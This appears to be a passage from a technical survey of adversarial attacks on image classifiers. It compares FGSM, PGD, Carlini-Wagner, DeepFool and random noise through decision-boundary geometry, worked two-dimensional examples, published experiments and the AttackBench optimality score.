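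The argument so far leaves out the number of classes and curvature. With several wrong classes, the cross-entropy gradient combines the directions towards all of them, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an image is at (0, 0), with one wrong class beyond the line x = 1 and another, equally probable, beyond y = 1. The gradient points diagonally between them, so following it reaches both lines at (1, 1), a distance of 1.41, although each line is only 1 away. If one wrong class is slightly more probable, recomputing the gradient along the way helps, because that class's probability grows and turns the path towards it.

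### Why random directions need so much more length

Only the part of a change that points towards the decision boundary moves the image closer to it. A random change of length one spreads its length over all d dimensions, so its component u towards the boundary is approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d. On MNIST this is 0.036.

A direction with component u crosses a flat boundary at a distance of r/u. Half of all directions have a negative u, and in this model they never cross. Among the other half, the median u is 0.674/√d, which gives a median crossing distance of about 1.48√d · r. The spread is wide:

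| Random directions that approach the boundary | MNIST, d = 784 | CIFAR-10, d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest tenth cross within | 17r | 34r |
| Median crossing | 41r | 82r |
| Longest tenth cross beyond | 223r | 441r |

Trying many random directions does not help much. On MNIST, a random direction crosses the decision boundary within 2r only if its component toward the boundary is at least 0.5, which is 14 standard deviations from the mean. The best of 1,000 random directions would typically still need about 9r.

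*Robustness of classifiers* proves a more general result for an attacker who draws k random directions and finds the shortest successful change among all their combinations. For a linear classifier, the length of that change is about √(d/k) · r with high probability. Pure noise is the case k = 1, and k = d gives the minimal distance r. An attacker limited to k = d/100 random directions therefore needs a change only about ten times as long as the minimum.

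For pure noise, the theorem shows how the distance grows with d but bounds the constant only loosely. With two classes and the theorem's failure parameter set to 0.05, the distance is between 0.31√d · r and 33√d · r with a probability of at least 70%. When k is at least 250, the bounds at the same setting are within about 14% of √(d/k) · r.

A second theorem extends the result to gently curved boundaries. It measures curvature by the largest ball that fits on either side of the boundary while touching it at a given point. For pure noise on MNIST, again with the parameter at 0.05, the ball's radius would have to be more than four million times r. Most of that figure comes from loose constants, but some limit on curvature is unavoidable because noise travels about 41r almost parallel to the boundary before crossing it. Over a sideways distance s, a boundary with radius of curvature R shifts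 by about s²/(2R). To keep that shift below r, R must be at least about 860r.

The √(d/k) rule nevertheless worked well in the paper's tests, which covered small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and two larger ones on ImageNet. The measured distance averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted one, for values of k down to a hundredth of d. On MNIST, though, a hundredth of d is still about eight dimensions. Both distances were also found with an attack, so an overestimate common to the two would cancel out in the ratio.

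*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* replaces the curvature condition with a weaker one, requiring only that the boundary lie between two parallel planes around its nearest point. The paper also tests VGG-19 on 30,000 ImageNet photographs, adding Gaussian noise only to nearly white pixels. It predicts that the noise length at which 15% of draws change the network's answer will be between 0.5√d and 2√d times the minimum. A flat boundary would give 0.96√d. The measured ratios stayed roughly within the predicted range, but rose above it for some images with many white pixels. White pixels often belong to the background, so the network's gradient there is probably not random.

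The flat-boundary prediction can also be far off. On Schott and colleagues' undefended MNIST network, the median distance was 1.1 for the iterated gradient attack and 5.2 for noise. If 1.1 were the true minimum, a flat boundary would put the noise distance at about 46, which is more than the length of any possible change to an MNIST image. Either the true minimum was about a ninth of what the attack found, or noise reached a curved part of the boundary or another class long before the predicted distance. The second explanation seems more likely.

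### From errors in noise to the nearest error

The same geometry links the share of noisy images that a classifier gets wrong to the distance of its nearest error. Add normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The component of that noise towards the boundary also has standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. Noise therefore crosses a flat boundary at distance r with probability Φ(−r/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for r gives the relation that Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used:

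r = −σ · Φ⁻¹(error rate)

With a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 away. The number of dimensions, d, affects only the typical length of the noise, which is σ√d. In three dimensions, that length is 0.17, which is less than the distance to the nearest error. On CIFAR-10, it is 5.54, about 24 times that distance. A classifier that noise fools only occasionally can therefore have errors very close to the clean image. Reducing the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million increases the distance only from 0.23 to 0.48.

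Ford and colleagues tested this relation by finding the noise level that caused 1% errors around each test image, then using PGD to look for the nearest error. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most images lay close to the prediction for a flat boundary. The largest deviation came from a CIFAR-10 network that had been trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training. Its errors were farther away than predicted, but PGD can overestimate distances, which may explain part of the gap.

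In one example, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08, which implies a boundary with that class at a distance of 0.246. PGD aimed at the same class found an error at 0.189, but an untargeted attack found a different wrong class, "indri", at 0.024. The relation can thus roughly predict the distance to one class and still overestimate the minimal fooling distance by a factor of ten.

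A related theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, holds for boundaries of any shape. It says that at least half of an image's noisy copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(error rate) of an error, where the error rate is the share of noisy copies the classifier gets wrong. But the clean image may be much farther from any error than the noisy copies are. Suppose a clean CIFAR-10 image sits at the centre of a ball of radius 5.71, and the classifier is wrong everywhere outside it. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, noise with σ = 0.1 again causes about 1% errors, but the nearest error is now 5.71 away instead of 0.23. Errors begin at the same distance in every direction, so white noise can fool the classifier with as small a change as Carlini-Wagner.

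### A boundary that bends

A two-dimensional example shows what recomputing the gradient does. The clean image is the point (0, 0.1), and the classifier is wrong wherever x + y² is greater than 2. The boundary is a parabola that wraps around the image, and the attacker must raise x + y² from 0.01 to above 2.

The gradient of x + y² is (1, 2y). At the clean image it is (1, 0.2), which is almost horizontal. A straight line in that direction crosses the boundary at (1.79, 0.46), at a distance of 1.83. The nearest boundary point is (0.46, 1.24), at a distance of 1.23. Following the gradient at the clean image therefore gives a change 48% longer than necessary.

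As y increases, the gradient tilts upwards, and an attack that recomputes it turns towards the nearer part of the boundary. With steps of length 0.5, the path is as follows:

| Step | Angle above horizontal | Position after the step | x + y² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11° | (0.49, 0.20) | 0.53 |
| 2 | 22° | (0.96, 0.38) | 1.10 |
| 3 | 37° | (1.35, 0.69) | 1.82 |
| 4 | 54° | (1.65, 1.09) | 2.83 |

The fourth step overshoots the boundary. With very small steps, the path crosses it at (1.12, 0.94), 1.40 from the clean image. *A Geometrical Approach to Evaluate the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) explains the advantage of multi-step attacks on networks in the same way: each change of direction reveals more of the local curvature.

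Recomputing the gradient removes most of the excess, but 1.40 is still 14% above the minimum. To get closer to the minimum, the attack has to reach the boundary and then move along it.

### Moving along the boundary

The shortest change that fools the classifier ends on the decision boundary and meets it at a right angle. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) builds an attack on these two conditions. The right angle is necessary because a change that met the boundary at a slant could be shortened by moving its endpoint slightly along the boundary.

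In the example, the change that ends at (1.12, 0.94) meets the boundary at 25 degrees away from a right angle. SuperDeepFool corrects this with a projection, which keeps only the part of the change perpendicular to the boundary at the crossing. One projection gives a change of length 1.27 that still fools the classifier. Shrinking that change until it just touches the boundary reduces its length to 1.24, almost the minimum.

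The older attack DeepFool, on which SuperDeepFool builds, has no such projection. At each step it recomputes the gradient, approximates the classifier as linear, and moves to the boundary of that approximation. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, its changes were still about 82 degrees from perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Adding the projection reduced the angle to about 44 degrees. On a small LeNet, DeepFool was within 27 degrees of perpendicular without the projection. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, the projection lowered the median L2 distance from 0.15 to 0.10 but raised the number of gradient computations from 14 to 32. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that DeepFool converges to the boundary under certain smoothness conditions, but not that it reaches the nearest point.

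Carlini-Wagner moves along the boundary because the sum it minimizes includes the squared length. In the two-dimensional example, the sum for a constant c is smallest at (c/2, 0.1/(1 − c)), if that point is short of the boundary. This point is (0.25, 0.20) for c = 0.5, (0.40, 0.50) for c = 0.8, and (0.45, 1.00) for c = 0.9. At c ≈ 0.92 the minimum reaches the boundary at its nearest point, (0.46, 1.24). If c is larger, the search may first cross the boundary somewhere else, but reducing the squared length then moves it along the boundary to the same point.

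### Why no theorem fixes the order

FGSM does surprisingly well in this example. Both entries of the gradient are positive, so the sign direction is (1, 1), at 45 degrees. It crosses the boundary at a distance of 1.32, compared with 1.40 for following the gradient itself in tiny steps. The nearest boundary point lies at 68 degrees, and the diagonal is closer to that direction than the nearly horizontal gradient is. PGD with sign steps follows the same diagonal, since neither entry of the gradient changes sign on the way, so it ties with FGSM again.

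Even white noise can beat FGSM in two dimensions, where about one random direction in eight crosses the boundary sooner than the sign direction does. This almost never happens near a flat boundary in 784 dimensions, but a theorem that ranked the attacks for every classifier and every image would have to cover the two-dimensional case too, as well as the ball around the CIFAR-10 image, where all directions tie. Hoffman and colleagues' order is therefore a finding about particular networks, and only experiments can show how far it extends.

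### How repeated search can fail

Symmetry can keep an attack from turning at all. If the clean image is moved to (0, 0), the gradient is (1, 0) there and all along the horizontal axis. An attack that recomputes the gradient therefore goes straight to (2, 0), although the two nearest boundary points, one above the axis and one below, are only 1.32 away. A small nudge off the axis does not prevent this. A path that starts at a height of 0.001 has risen to only about 0.05 when it reaches the boundary.

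The change that ends at (2, 0) also meets the boundary at a right angle, so a right angle does not prove that a change is minimal. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* gives a further condition. Where a boundary curves towards the clean image, its nearest point must have a radius of curvature greater than its distance from the image. At (2, 0) the radius is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so a closer point must exist.

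Random starts break the symmetry, but they can send the search to the wrong part of the boundary. With the clean image back at (0, 0.1), a start at (0, −0.1) leads to the lower half of the parabola. The nearest point there is 1.42 away, 15% farther than the true minimum, and no small movement along the boundary shortens that distance. Restarts reduce this risk, and *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) recommends more of them for networks that behave less linearly.

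Step size also affects how small a change the attack finds. The path with steps of 0.5 ended 1.92 from the clean image, farther than the 1.83 reached by following the first gradient in a straight line. Bisecting the last step would reduce the 1.92 to 1.56. Small steps avoid the overshoot, but the search may run out of steps. On one robust MNIST network, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that the minimum-norm attack FMN fooled the network on 89% of images with 1,000 steps and on 67.8% with 100. Carlini-Wagner fooled the same network on fewer than 5% of images, despite using 90,000 gradients per image.

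### What theory can show about trained networks

The strongest theorems about gradient attacks concern networks with random weights. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, consider inputs of length √d. With high probability, the network's output and the length of its gradient are both of constant size, regardless of d. The gradient also barely changes over distances much shorter than √d. One step of constant length along the gradient is therefore enough to flip the answer.

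In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove a similar result for random convolutional networks, the type researchers usually apply to images. It holds with probability at least 95% for networks with a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions. For typical inputs, the step has length of order ‖x‖₂/√d, the root-mean-square pixel value. This is the smallest possible distance up to a constant factor.

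Because that constant is unspecified, the theorem can only separate attacks that differ by a large factor. White noise needs about √d times the minimum change near a flat boundary, so the theory clearly separates it from a gradient step when d is large. FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner may differ by only 25% or a factor of two, so the theorem can't rank them. Both theorems also concern steps along the gradient itself, whereas FGSM uses its sign.

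Training makes networks less linear. If the loss were linear, one-step and multi-step attacks would succeed about equally often. *Batch-in-Batch* (2024) compared a one-step attack with ten-step PGD while training networks on CIFAR-10. For two standard forms of adversarial training, the multi-step attack's success rate became much higher than the one-step attack's as training went on. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) likewise takes the higher success rates of multi-step attacks as evidence that standard classifiers are not entirely linear over the distances that attacks move an input.

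*Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that training against one-step attacks can produce a sharp bend close to the training images, which makes the linear approximation unreliable. Bubeck and colleagues note that networks trained this way resist one-step attacks but still fail against multi-step ones, and that explaining this theoretically remains a challenge.

Some theorems imply that every classifier must have errors near most images if each class of images spreads fairly evenly through the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) examine this central assumption in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. One theorem they discuss implies that, if a class were perfectly uniform and the classifier assigned it less than half of the space, more than 99% of its images would be misclassified or lie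 within an L2 distance of 1 of an error. Real image classes occupy tiny regions, so the theorem guarantees nothing for them. Attacks still became easier when the researchers raised the resolution of the same pictures. They leave open whether the geometry and the data or the networks' architecture caused this.

Curvature measurements help explain why noise can match the prediction for a flat boundary on networks where iterative attacks still benefit from the boundary's curvature. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* calculates the curvature at 50 boundary points of CIFAR-10 networks, using a method it presents as a correction to earlier estimates. At every point, the boundary curved towards the clean image in some directions and away from it in others. The curvature was much larger among directions found by an attack than among random ones. The boundary is therefore nearly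 flat as far as noise is concerned, while an attack works in the directions where it curves most.

Adversarial training made these boundaries flatter, which by itself should narrow the gap between one-step and multi-step attacks. But it also moved the boundaries farther from the images, and over a longer distance even slight curvature can considerably change the direction of the attack path.

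## Experiments that run the attacks on the same network

Geometry separates white noise from the gradient attacks but doesn't determine the order of FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner. Running the attacks on the same trained networks and images tests that order directly. Hoffman and colleagues did this with all four attacks, and three other papers used overlapping sets. Multi-step attacks nearly always beat single-step ones in these experiments. Carlini-Wagner's lead over PGD depends much more on the norm used to measure the change, and white noise comes last except on networks whose gradients mislead the other attacks.

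### The 2019 comparison

Hoffman and colleagues tested a training method called Jacobian regularisation, which penalises large derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels. They compared the four attacks in an appendix, and they cite that comparison to support their view that Carlini-Wagner gives a more reliable distance to the decision boundary than PGD.

The experiments used three network designs. LeNet′, a modernised version of a small network from 1998, has two convolutional layers and classifies MNIST digits. DDNet, which has four convolutional layers, and the deeper ResNet-18 classify CIFAR-10 photographs. Each design was trained with and without a defence, giving six networks, and each attack ran on 1,000 test images per network. The defence combined Jacobian regularisation with adversarial training on FGSM images, with ε drawn at random between 0 and 0.01. These values are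 small compared with the 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 that Mądry and colleagues used.

PGD took sign steps of 1/255 and kept every pixel within 32/255 of its clean value on MNIST and within 16/255 on CIFAR-10. Carlini-Wagner used the f₆ penalty and the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.005. Ten rounds of binary search adjusted its constant c, starting from 0.01. For every attack, the distance was the L2 length of the change to the image, measured before the networks rescale their inputs.

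Carlini-Wagner needed the smallest changes to fool the network, then PGD, then FGSM, then white noise. Hoffman and colleagues describe this order as "duly respecting the complexity of the search methods", and they warn that FGSM and PGD can misrepresent where the closest boundary lies. They published accuracy-distance curves without median distances, and the order of the curves may not hold for every image.

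The PGD curve for the defended MNIST network has a kink, which Hoffman and colleagues attribute to the limit on how much each pixel can change. A pixel that always moves in the same direction reaches the limit after 32 steps and can then only stay there or move back, so the total change stops growing at an L2 length of 3.5 or less. Most images that the network still classifies correctly at that point stay correctly classified. The attack probably fooled the undefended MNIST network sooner. On a similar network, Schott and colleagues found that an iterated sign attack needed a median pixel change of only 0.08, well inside the limit of about 0.125. Hoffman and colleagues call the limit unnatural and say they imposed it only because it is customary.

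Carlini-Wagner fooled almost every image on LeNet′ and DDNet. On ResNet-18 it failed on some images, so its curve stops falling beyond a certain distance. The same happened on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. Hoffman and colleagues had not carefully tuned the attack's settings and did not resolve the problem. If another attack fools the remaining images, its curve eventually drops below Carlini-Wagner's, so the ranking on ResNet-18 is reliable only at shorter distances.

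### What the design favours

FGSM and PGD took sign steps, which are longer than necessary in the L2 norm that the ranking uses. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026), single sign steps at ε = 4/255 had a measured mean L2 length of 0.33. Steps along the gradient itself, with the same limit on the largest pixel change, had a mean length of 0.08 because most pixels barely moved. The longer step also raises the loss more, so FGSM does not necessarily need four times the distance to fool a network. Near a flat boundary with normally distributed weights, sign steps need about 25% more distance than gradient steps.

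PGD's step length matters more on CIFAR-10, where one sign step of 1/255 has an L2 length of about 0.22. Carlini and Wagner attacked a CIFAR-10 network of the same design as DDNet, and their L2 attack's mean change was 0.17. That mean includes zeros for the fifth of the images that the network already misclassified, so the mean for the rest was about 0.21. PGD's first step is therefore about as long as Carlini-Wagner's average total change, and Hoffman and colleagues do not describe bisecting the last step to shorten it. The step size therefore accounts for some of Carlini-Wagner's lead on CIFAR-10.

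On MNIST, a step is at most 0.11 long. The Carlini-Wagner attack's mean distance on Carlini and Wagner's MNIST network was 1.36, about twelve times as long, so the coarse steps can explain little of the gap. The MNIST networks are therefore the better test of these two attacks.

PGD also did not search over budgets for a smaller change, and the attacks used very unequal amounts of computation. PGD's pixels can reach their limits after 16 or 32 gradients, while Carlini-Wagner would take 10,000 gradients per image to try 10 values of c at 1,000 steps each. Cinà and colleagues designed AttackBench to remove this kind of imbalance.

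PGD and Carlini-Wagner thus differ in norm, loss function, step size and computation, and only Carlini-Wagner is designed to keep the change small, so the experiment doesn't show which difference produced the gap. FGSM and PGD are easier to compare because both follow the sign of the same cross-entropy gradient, except that PGD recomputes it at each step. PGD ranked ahead of FGSM even though its coarse steps, if anything, put it at a disadvantage. When an image is misclassified within the first PGD step, both attacks are moving along the same line, and FGSM can report a shorter distance if its magnitude rises in finer increments.

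### One step against many

Carlini and Wagner had already compared attacks on their own networks. They wrote their own versions of FGSM and of the iterated sign attack, which is PGD without a random start, and searched for the smallest ε at which each succeeded. They measured distances in L-infinity, the norm both attacks are designed for, and compared the results with the L-infinity version of their own attack. The table gives mean distances over the first 1,000 test images. "Closest class" is the easiest wrong class to reach, and "random class" is a wrong class picked at random.

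| Attack | MNIST, closest class | MNIST, random class | CIFAR-10, closest class | CIFAR-10, random class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.22 | 0.26 (42% success) | 0.015 (99% success) | 0.029 (51% success) |
| Iterated sign attack | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.0078 | 0.014 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity version | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.0092 | 0.013 |

FGSM needed 1.6 times as much distance as the iterated attack to reach the closest class on MNIST and 1.9 times as much on CIFAR-10. Its mean distances for a random class are misleadingly low because they cover only successful attacks, and FGSM failed on about half of the images.

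The two attacks rank in the same order in L2 when both follow the gradient itself instead of its sign. On Schott and colleagues' undefended MNIST network, the median distance for the one-step attack was about 1.3 times that for the iterated attack. In L-infinity, the medians were 0.10 for the one-step attack and 0.08 for the iterated one.

The broadest comparison of one-step and many-step attacks comes from Dong, Fu and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, the 2020 conference version of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*. They attacked eight CIFAR-10 networks with all 10,000 test images. To find the smallest successful ε, they ran the iterated sign attack for 20 steps at each trial value, with a step size of 0.15ε in most experiments. They left out PGD with random starts because they considered it very similar to the iterated attack. Their median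 L-infinity distances also cover DeepFool and NATTACK.

| Network | FGSM | Iterated sign attack | DeepFool | NATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, undefended | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 0.039 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.030 |
| TRADES, another form of adversarial training | 0.047 | 0.037 | 0.047 | 0.037 |
| DeepDefense, trained to need larger changes | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
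| Convex, trained for provable robustness | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| JPEG compression of the input | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.000 |
| RSE, which averages over random noise | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.031 |
| ADP, three networks trained to be diverse | 0.037 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.005 |

The iterated attack found smaller changes than FGSM on seven networks, while on DeepDefense the two medians are equal after rounding to three decimals. The gap ranges from 6% on the provably trained network to a factor of 4.6 on ADP. At a budget of 8/255, ADP's accuracy was 56.0% under FGSM and 12.2% under the iterated attack.

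FGSM needed about 1.3 times the distance of the iterated attack on the two adversarially trained networks and roughly 2.5 times on the undefended one. Flatter boundaries after adversarial training would produce this pattern. The evidence is weak because rounding alone means the undefended ratio could be anywhere from 1.8 to 3.7, and the networks differ in design. But on MNIST, Schott and colleagues found the same ratio, 1.25, on their undefended network and on the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

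### Carlini-Wagner against the iterated attacks

In L-infinity, Carlini-Wagner and the iterated sign attack find perturbations of nearly the same size. In the closest-class results, Carlini-Wagner's mean perturbation was 7% smaller on MNIST, and the iterated attack's was 15% smaller on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 result contradicts the claim in Carlini and Wagner's abstract that their attacks are never worse than earlier ones. In their discussion, they call the L-infinity attacks comparable in quality to prior work, with a higher success rate. Their attack was about ten times slower than the iterated one.

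They repeated the comparison on Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet. FGSM, the iterated attack and Carlini-Wagner all needed a mean pixel change of 0.004 to cause any error. That is one level on the 8-bit scale, so the tie may hide differences between the attacks. The attacks did differ when they had to reach a particular class. For a random class, Carlini-Wagner needed 0.006 and always succeeded, the iterated attack needed 0.01 and succeeded on 99% of images, and FGSM succeeded on 2%. For the class to which the network gave the lowest probability, Carlini-Wagner needed 0.01 and the iterated attack 0.03, while FGSM never succeeded. Carlini-Wagner's advantage in L-infinity is therefore mostly in reaching a chosen class, which isn't necessary when measuring the smallest change that fools the network.

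In L2, Carlini and Wagner compared their attack only with DeepFool:

| Dataset | Carlini-Wagner, mean L2 | DeepFool, mean L2 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.91 |

These leads are large, but they are over DeepFool, not PGD. Schott and colleagues ran DeepFool and an iterated L2 attack on the same undefended MNIST network and got medians of 1.2 and 1.1. An iterated L2 gradient attack might therefore also need somewhat smaller changes than DeepFool on Carlini and Wagner's networks, and come closer to Carlini-Wagner than Hoffman and colleagues' sign-step version did. This evidence is only suggestive, because the networks and DeepFool implementations differed. Dong and colleagues also ran Carlini-Wagner in L2, for 100 iterations, but they list medians only in L-infinity.

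A minimum-norm attack doesn't always find smaller changes than a fixed-budget attack with a good search over ε. DeepFool is designed to find the smallest change, yet in Dong and colleagues' table its median change was larger than the iterated sign attack's on five of the eight networks and smaller on only two. On the PGD-trained network and on RSE, it was slightly larger than even FGSM's. Carlini-Wagner can also fail badly, as it did on Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' robust MNIST network.

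### When white noise is not last

Schott and colleagues measured noise alongside gradient attacks on several MNIST networks, although they did not run Carlini-Wagner. Besides the undefended network, they tested one that first turns every pixel fully black or white, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, and their own model, ABS. ABS learns a separate model of what each digit looks like and picks the digit that best explains the image. These are the median L2 distances:

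| Attack | Undefended | Black-or-white input | Mądry and colleagues | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 5.2 | 3.4 | 5.4 | 10.9 |
| One gradient step | 1.4 | 1.4 | ∞ | 3.5 (estimated gradients) |
| Iterated gradient attack | 1.1 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 3.1 (estimated gradients) |
| DeepFool | 1.2 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 2.4 (estimated gradients) |
| Boundary Attack | 1.2 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

Noise needed the largest changes on the undefended network, the black-or-white network and ABS, and the single-step gradient attack needed changes at least as large as the iterated one. The order was different on the adversarially trained network, where noise needed a median change of 5.4, DeepFool needed 9.0, and the single-step attack failed on more than half of the images. The iterated attack needed 4.8, only slightly less than noise.

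All four of those figures are far too high. The Boundary Attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the clean one, found a median of 1.4 using only the network's predicted class. The gradient attacks had therefore missed much smaller changes that fool the network. A likely reason is gradient masking, in which a network's gradients are useless to an attack even though such changes exist. Replacing the exact gradients with numerical estimates lowered the iterated attack's median from 4.8 to 3.4 and DeepFool's from 9.0 to 5.1, which supports this explanation because estimates should not work better than exact gradients on an ordinary network.

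Mądry and colleagues had trained this network against L-infinity changes, and their conjecture about PGD's strength concerned loss rather than distance. Schott and colleagues point out that the original paper reported a median L2 distance above 5 for the network, more than three times the distance the Boundary Attack found.

The median can also hide that noise is weaker than another attack at small distances and overtakes it only at larger ones. On the adversarially trained network, at an L2 distance of 1.5, noise left 96% of images correctly classified and DeepFool left 91%, but noise was the stronger attack by the time it had fooled half of the images. The difference is more extreme on the network with black-or-white input. With estimated gradients, the iterated attack brought accuracy down to 50% at a distance of 1.5, where noise still left 92%. But the iterated attack then got stuck and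 never fooled more than half of the images, so its median is infinite, while noise's is 3.4. The median therefore ranks noise as the stronger attack, even though it is clearly weaker at small distances.

Random changes also become much more effective when the attacker learns from them. NATTACK draws random changes around the image, checks how the network's scores respond, and shifts the distribution it draws from towards changes that work, all without computing the network's gradient. In Dong and colleagues' table, with up to 20,000 queries, it matched the iterated sign attack's median on five of the eight networks. It found smaller changes on JPEG and ADP but did worse on RSE, whose own randomness makes the feedback unreliable. White noise ranks last more because it picks its direction blindly than because it lacks gradients.

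### Newer networks

Recent experiments often run several of these attacks on vision transformers, which process an image as a series of patches, but their settings rarely allow a ranking by distance. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) attacked VGG16, an older convolutional network, and the transformer ViT-B/16. It stated a budget of 8/255 and used the L-infinity norm for PGD and the iterated sign attack, and the L2 norm for Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool.

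| Attack | Success on VGG16 | Success on ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 100% |
| PGD | 95% | 89% |
| Iterated sign attack | 84% | 68% |
| DeepFool | 82% | 53% |

Carlini-Wagner again has the highest success rate, but that rate does not show how large its changes were, and an attack that minimises distance normally has no fixed limit on their size. The ranking also calls for caution because PGD and the iterated sign attack differ by 21 percentage points on the transformer, although the two algorithms are almost the same. Settings such as the random start or the number of steps probably account for the difference.

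The settings are even less comparable in *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026), which tests how well a new transformer design resists attack. Its Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so before clipping its L2 norm is about 3.2 times that of the FGSM change at 8/255. Carlini-Wagner runs for 50 steps at c = 1, with no search over c. PGD has a budget of 0.1 and takes five steps of 2/255 from a random start. If the start is uniform within the budget, it moves each pixel by 0.05 on average, and the five steps together can add at most 0.039, so the PGD attack is largely noise. The results can't be used to rank the attacks, though the settings may be reasonable for comparing network designs.

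Other studies use a single attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) used only PGD on LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision, two models that answer questions about pictures.

*Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) compares the changes that FGSM and seven-step PGD make to the same images at the same budget, on two kinds of transformer, Swin and ViT. It measures the angle between the two changes and the ratio of the losses they reach. At small budgets the changes were very similar, and FGSM was a good substitute for PGD. As the budget grew, the changes pointed in increasingly different directions and FGSM's loss fell below PGD's. This would happen if the loss surface were nearly linear close to the image and curved farther out. On such networks, FGSM and PGD should fool the classifier with changes of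 similar size when an image is close to the decision boundary, and PGD should find smaller changes than FGSM when the image is farther away.

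## Benchmarks that give every attack the same budget

In Hoffman and colleagues' comparison, Carlini-Wagner could use far more computation than PGD. AttackBench, by Cinà and colleagues, removes that advantage by limiting every attack to 2,000 queries per image. Under this limit, one-step attacks still need much larger changes than most multi-step ones. But Carlini-Wagner has no clear lead over PGD in L2, and it falls behind PGD in L-infinity.

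### How the benchmark runs an attack

The benchmark covers 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, from six software libraries and the inventors' code. It tests attacks under four norms: L0, L1 (the sum of the absolute pixel changes), L2 and L-infinity. L2 has the most implementations, 42. All 102 ran on five CIFAR-10 networks with the full test set of 10,000 images, and 35 ran on four ImageNet networks with 5,000 images. Cinà and colleagues give the total as 815 experiments, but their breakdown adds up to 650.

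They label the CIFAR-10 networks C1 to C5:

- C1 is undefended.
- C2 has a certified defence, which means that its training makes it easier to prove that small changes cannot fool it.
- C3 had adversarial training meant to carry over to attacks it had not seen.
- C4 has a defence that works by making gradients less useful.
- C5 had adversarial training with additional generated images.

A wrapper around each network counts forward and backward passes. Once an attack has used 2,000 passes on an image, the wrapper returns the correct class as the prediction and zero as the gradient. The attack keeps running without an error but gets no new information, so the benchmark can limit any attack without changing its code.

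Most implementations ran with their default settings. The main exception was Carlini-Wagner. Most versions of it take 10,000 steps for each of several values of c, so Cinà and colleagues shortened the attack to fit the whole search over c within 2,000 queries. For fixed-budget attacks such as PGD, the ten trials of the budget search also share a total of 2,000 queries.

Some attacks use far fewer queries than the limit allows. A one-step attack takes about 60 queries per image, and Foolbox's DeepFool took about 160 on C1. Neither can use the rest, so a higher limit would not raise their scores.

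### The optimality score

The optimality score compares the area under an attack's accuracy-distance curve with the area under the best curve, which uses the smallest change that any tested attack found for each image. A stronger attack has a smaller area under its curve.

Let A₀ be the network's accuracy on clean images and ε₀ the distance at which the best curve reaches zero. Then

area(attack) = ∫ accuracy(ε) dε, from 0 to ε₀

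score(attack) = 100 × (A₀ε₀ − area(attack)) / (A₀ε₀ − area(best))

The product A₀ε₀ is the area that remains if an attack fools no image within ε₀. Such an attack therefore scores 0, and one that matches the best result on every image scores 100. The formula in the paper uses the accuracy at ε₀ instead of A₀, but the paper's text makes clear that it should be the clean accuracy. Scionis and colleagues write the formula with clean accuracy.

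The area is easy to calculate from a list of distances. With n images, each image holds the curve up by 1/n until an attack fools the network on it, so the area is the average distance, with any distance above ε₀ counted as ε₀. For the five invented images used earlier to draw accuracy-distance curves, ε₀ is 2.4 and A₀ is 0.8:

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Best of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (already misclassified) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
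| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 5 | failed, counts as 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Area (average) | 1.06 | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| Score | 95.6 | 86.7 | 100 |

A₀ε₀ is 1.92, so attack A scores 100 × (1.92 − 1.06) / (1.92 − 1.02) = 95.6. It ranks above B even though it never fooled the network on image 5. A failure counts as a success at ε₀, so failures don't make the average infinite. Here the failure doesn't lower A's score, because image 5 is the image that sets ε₀.

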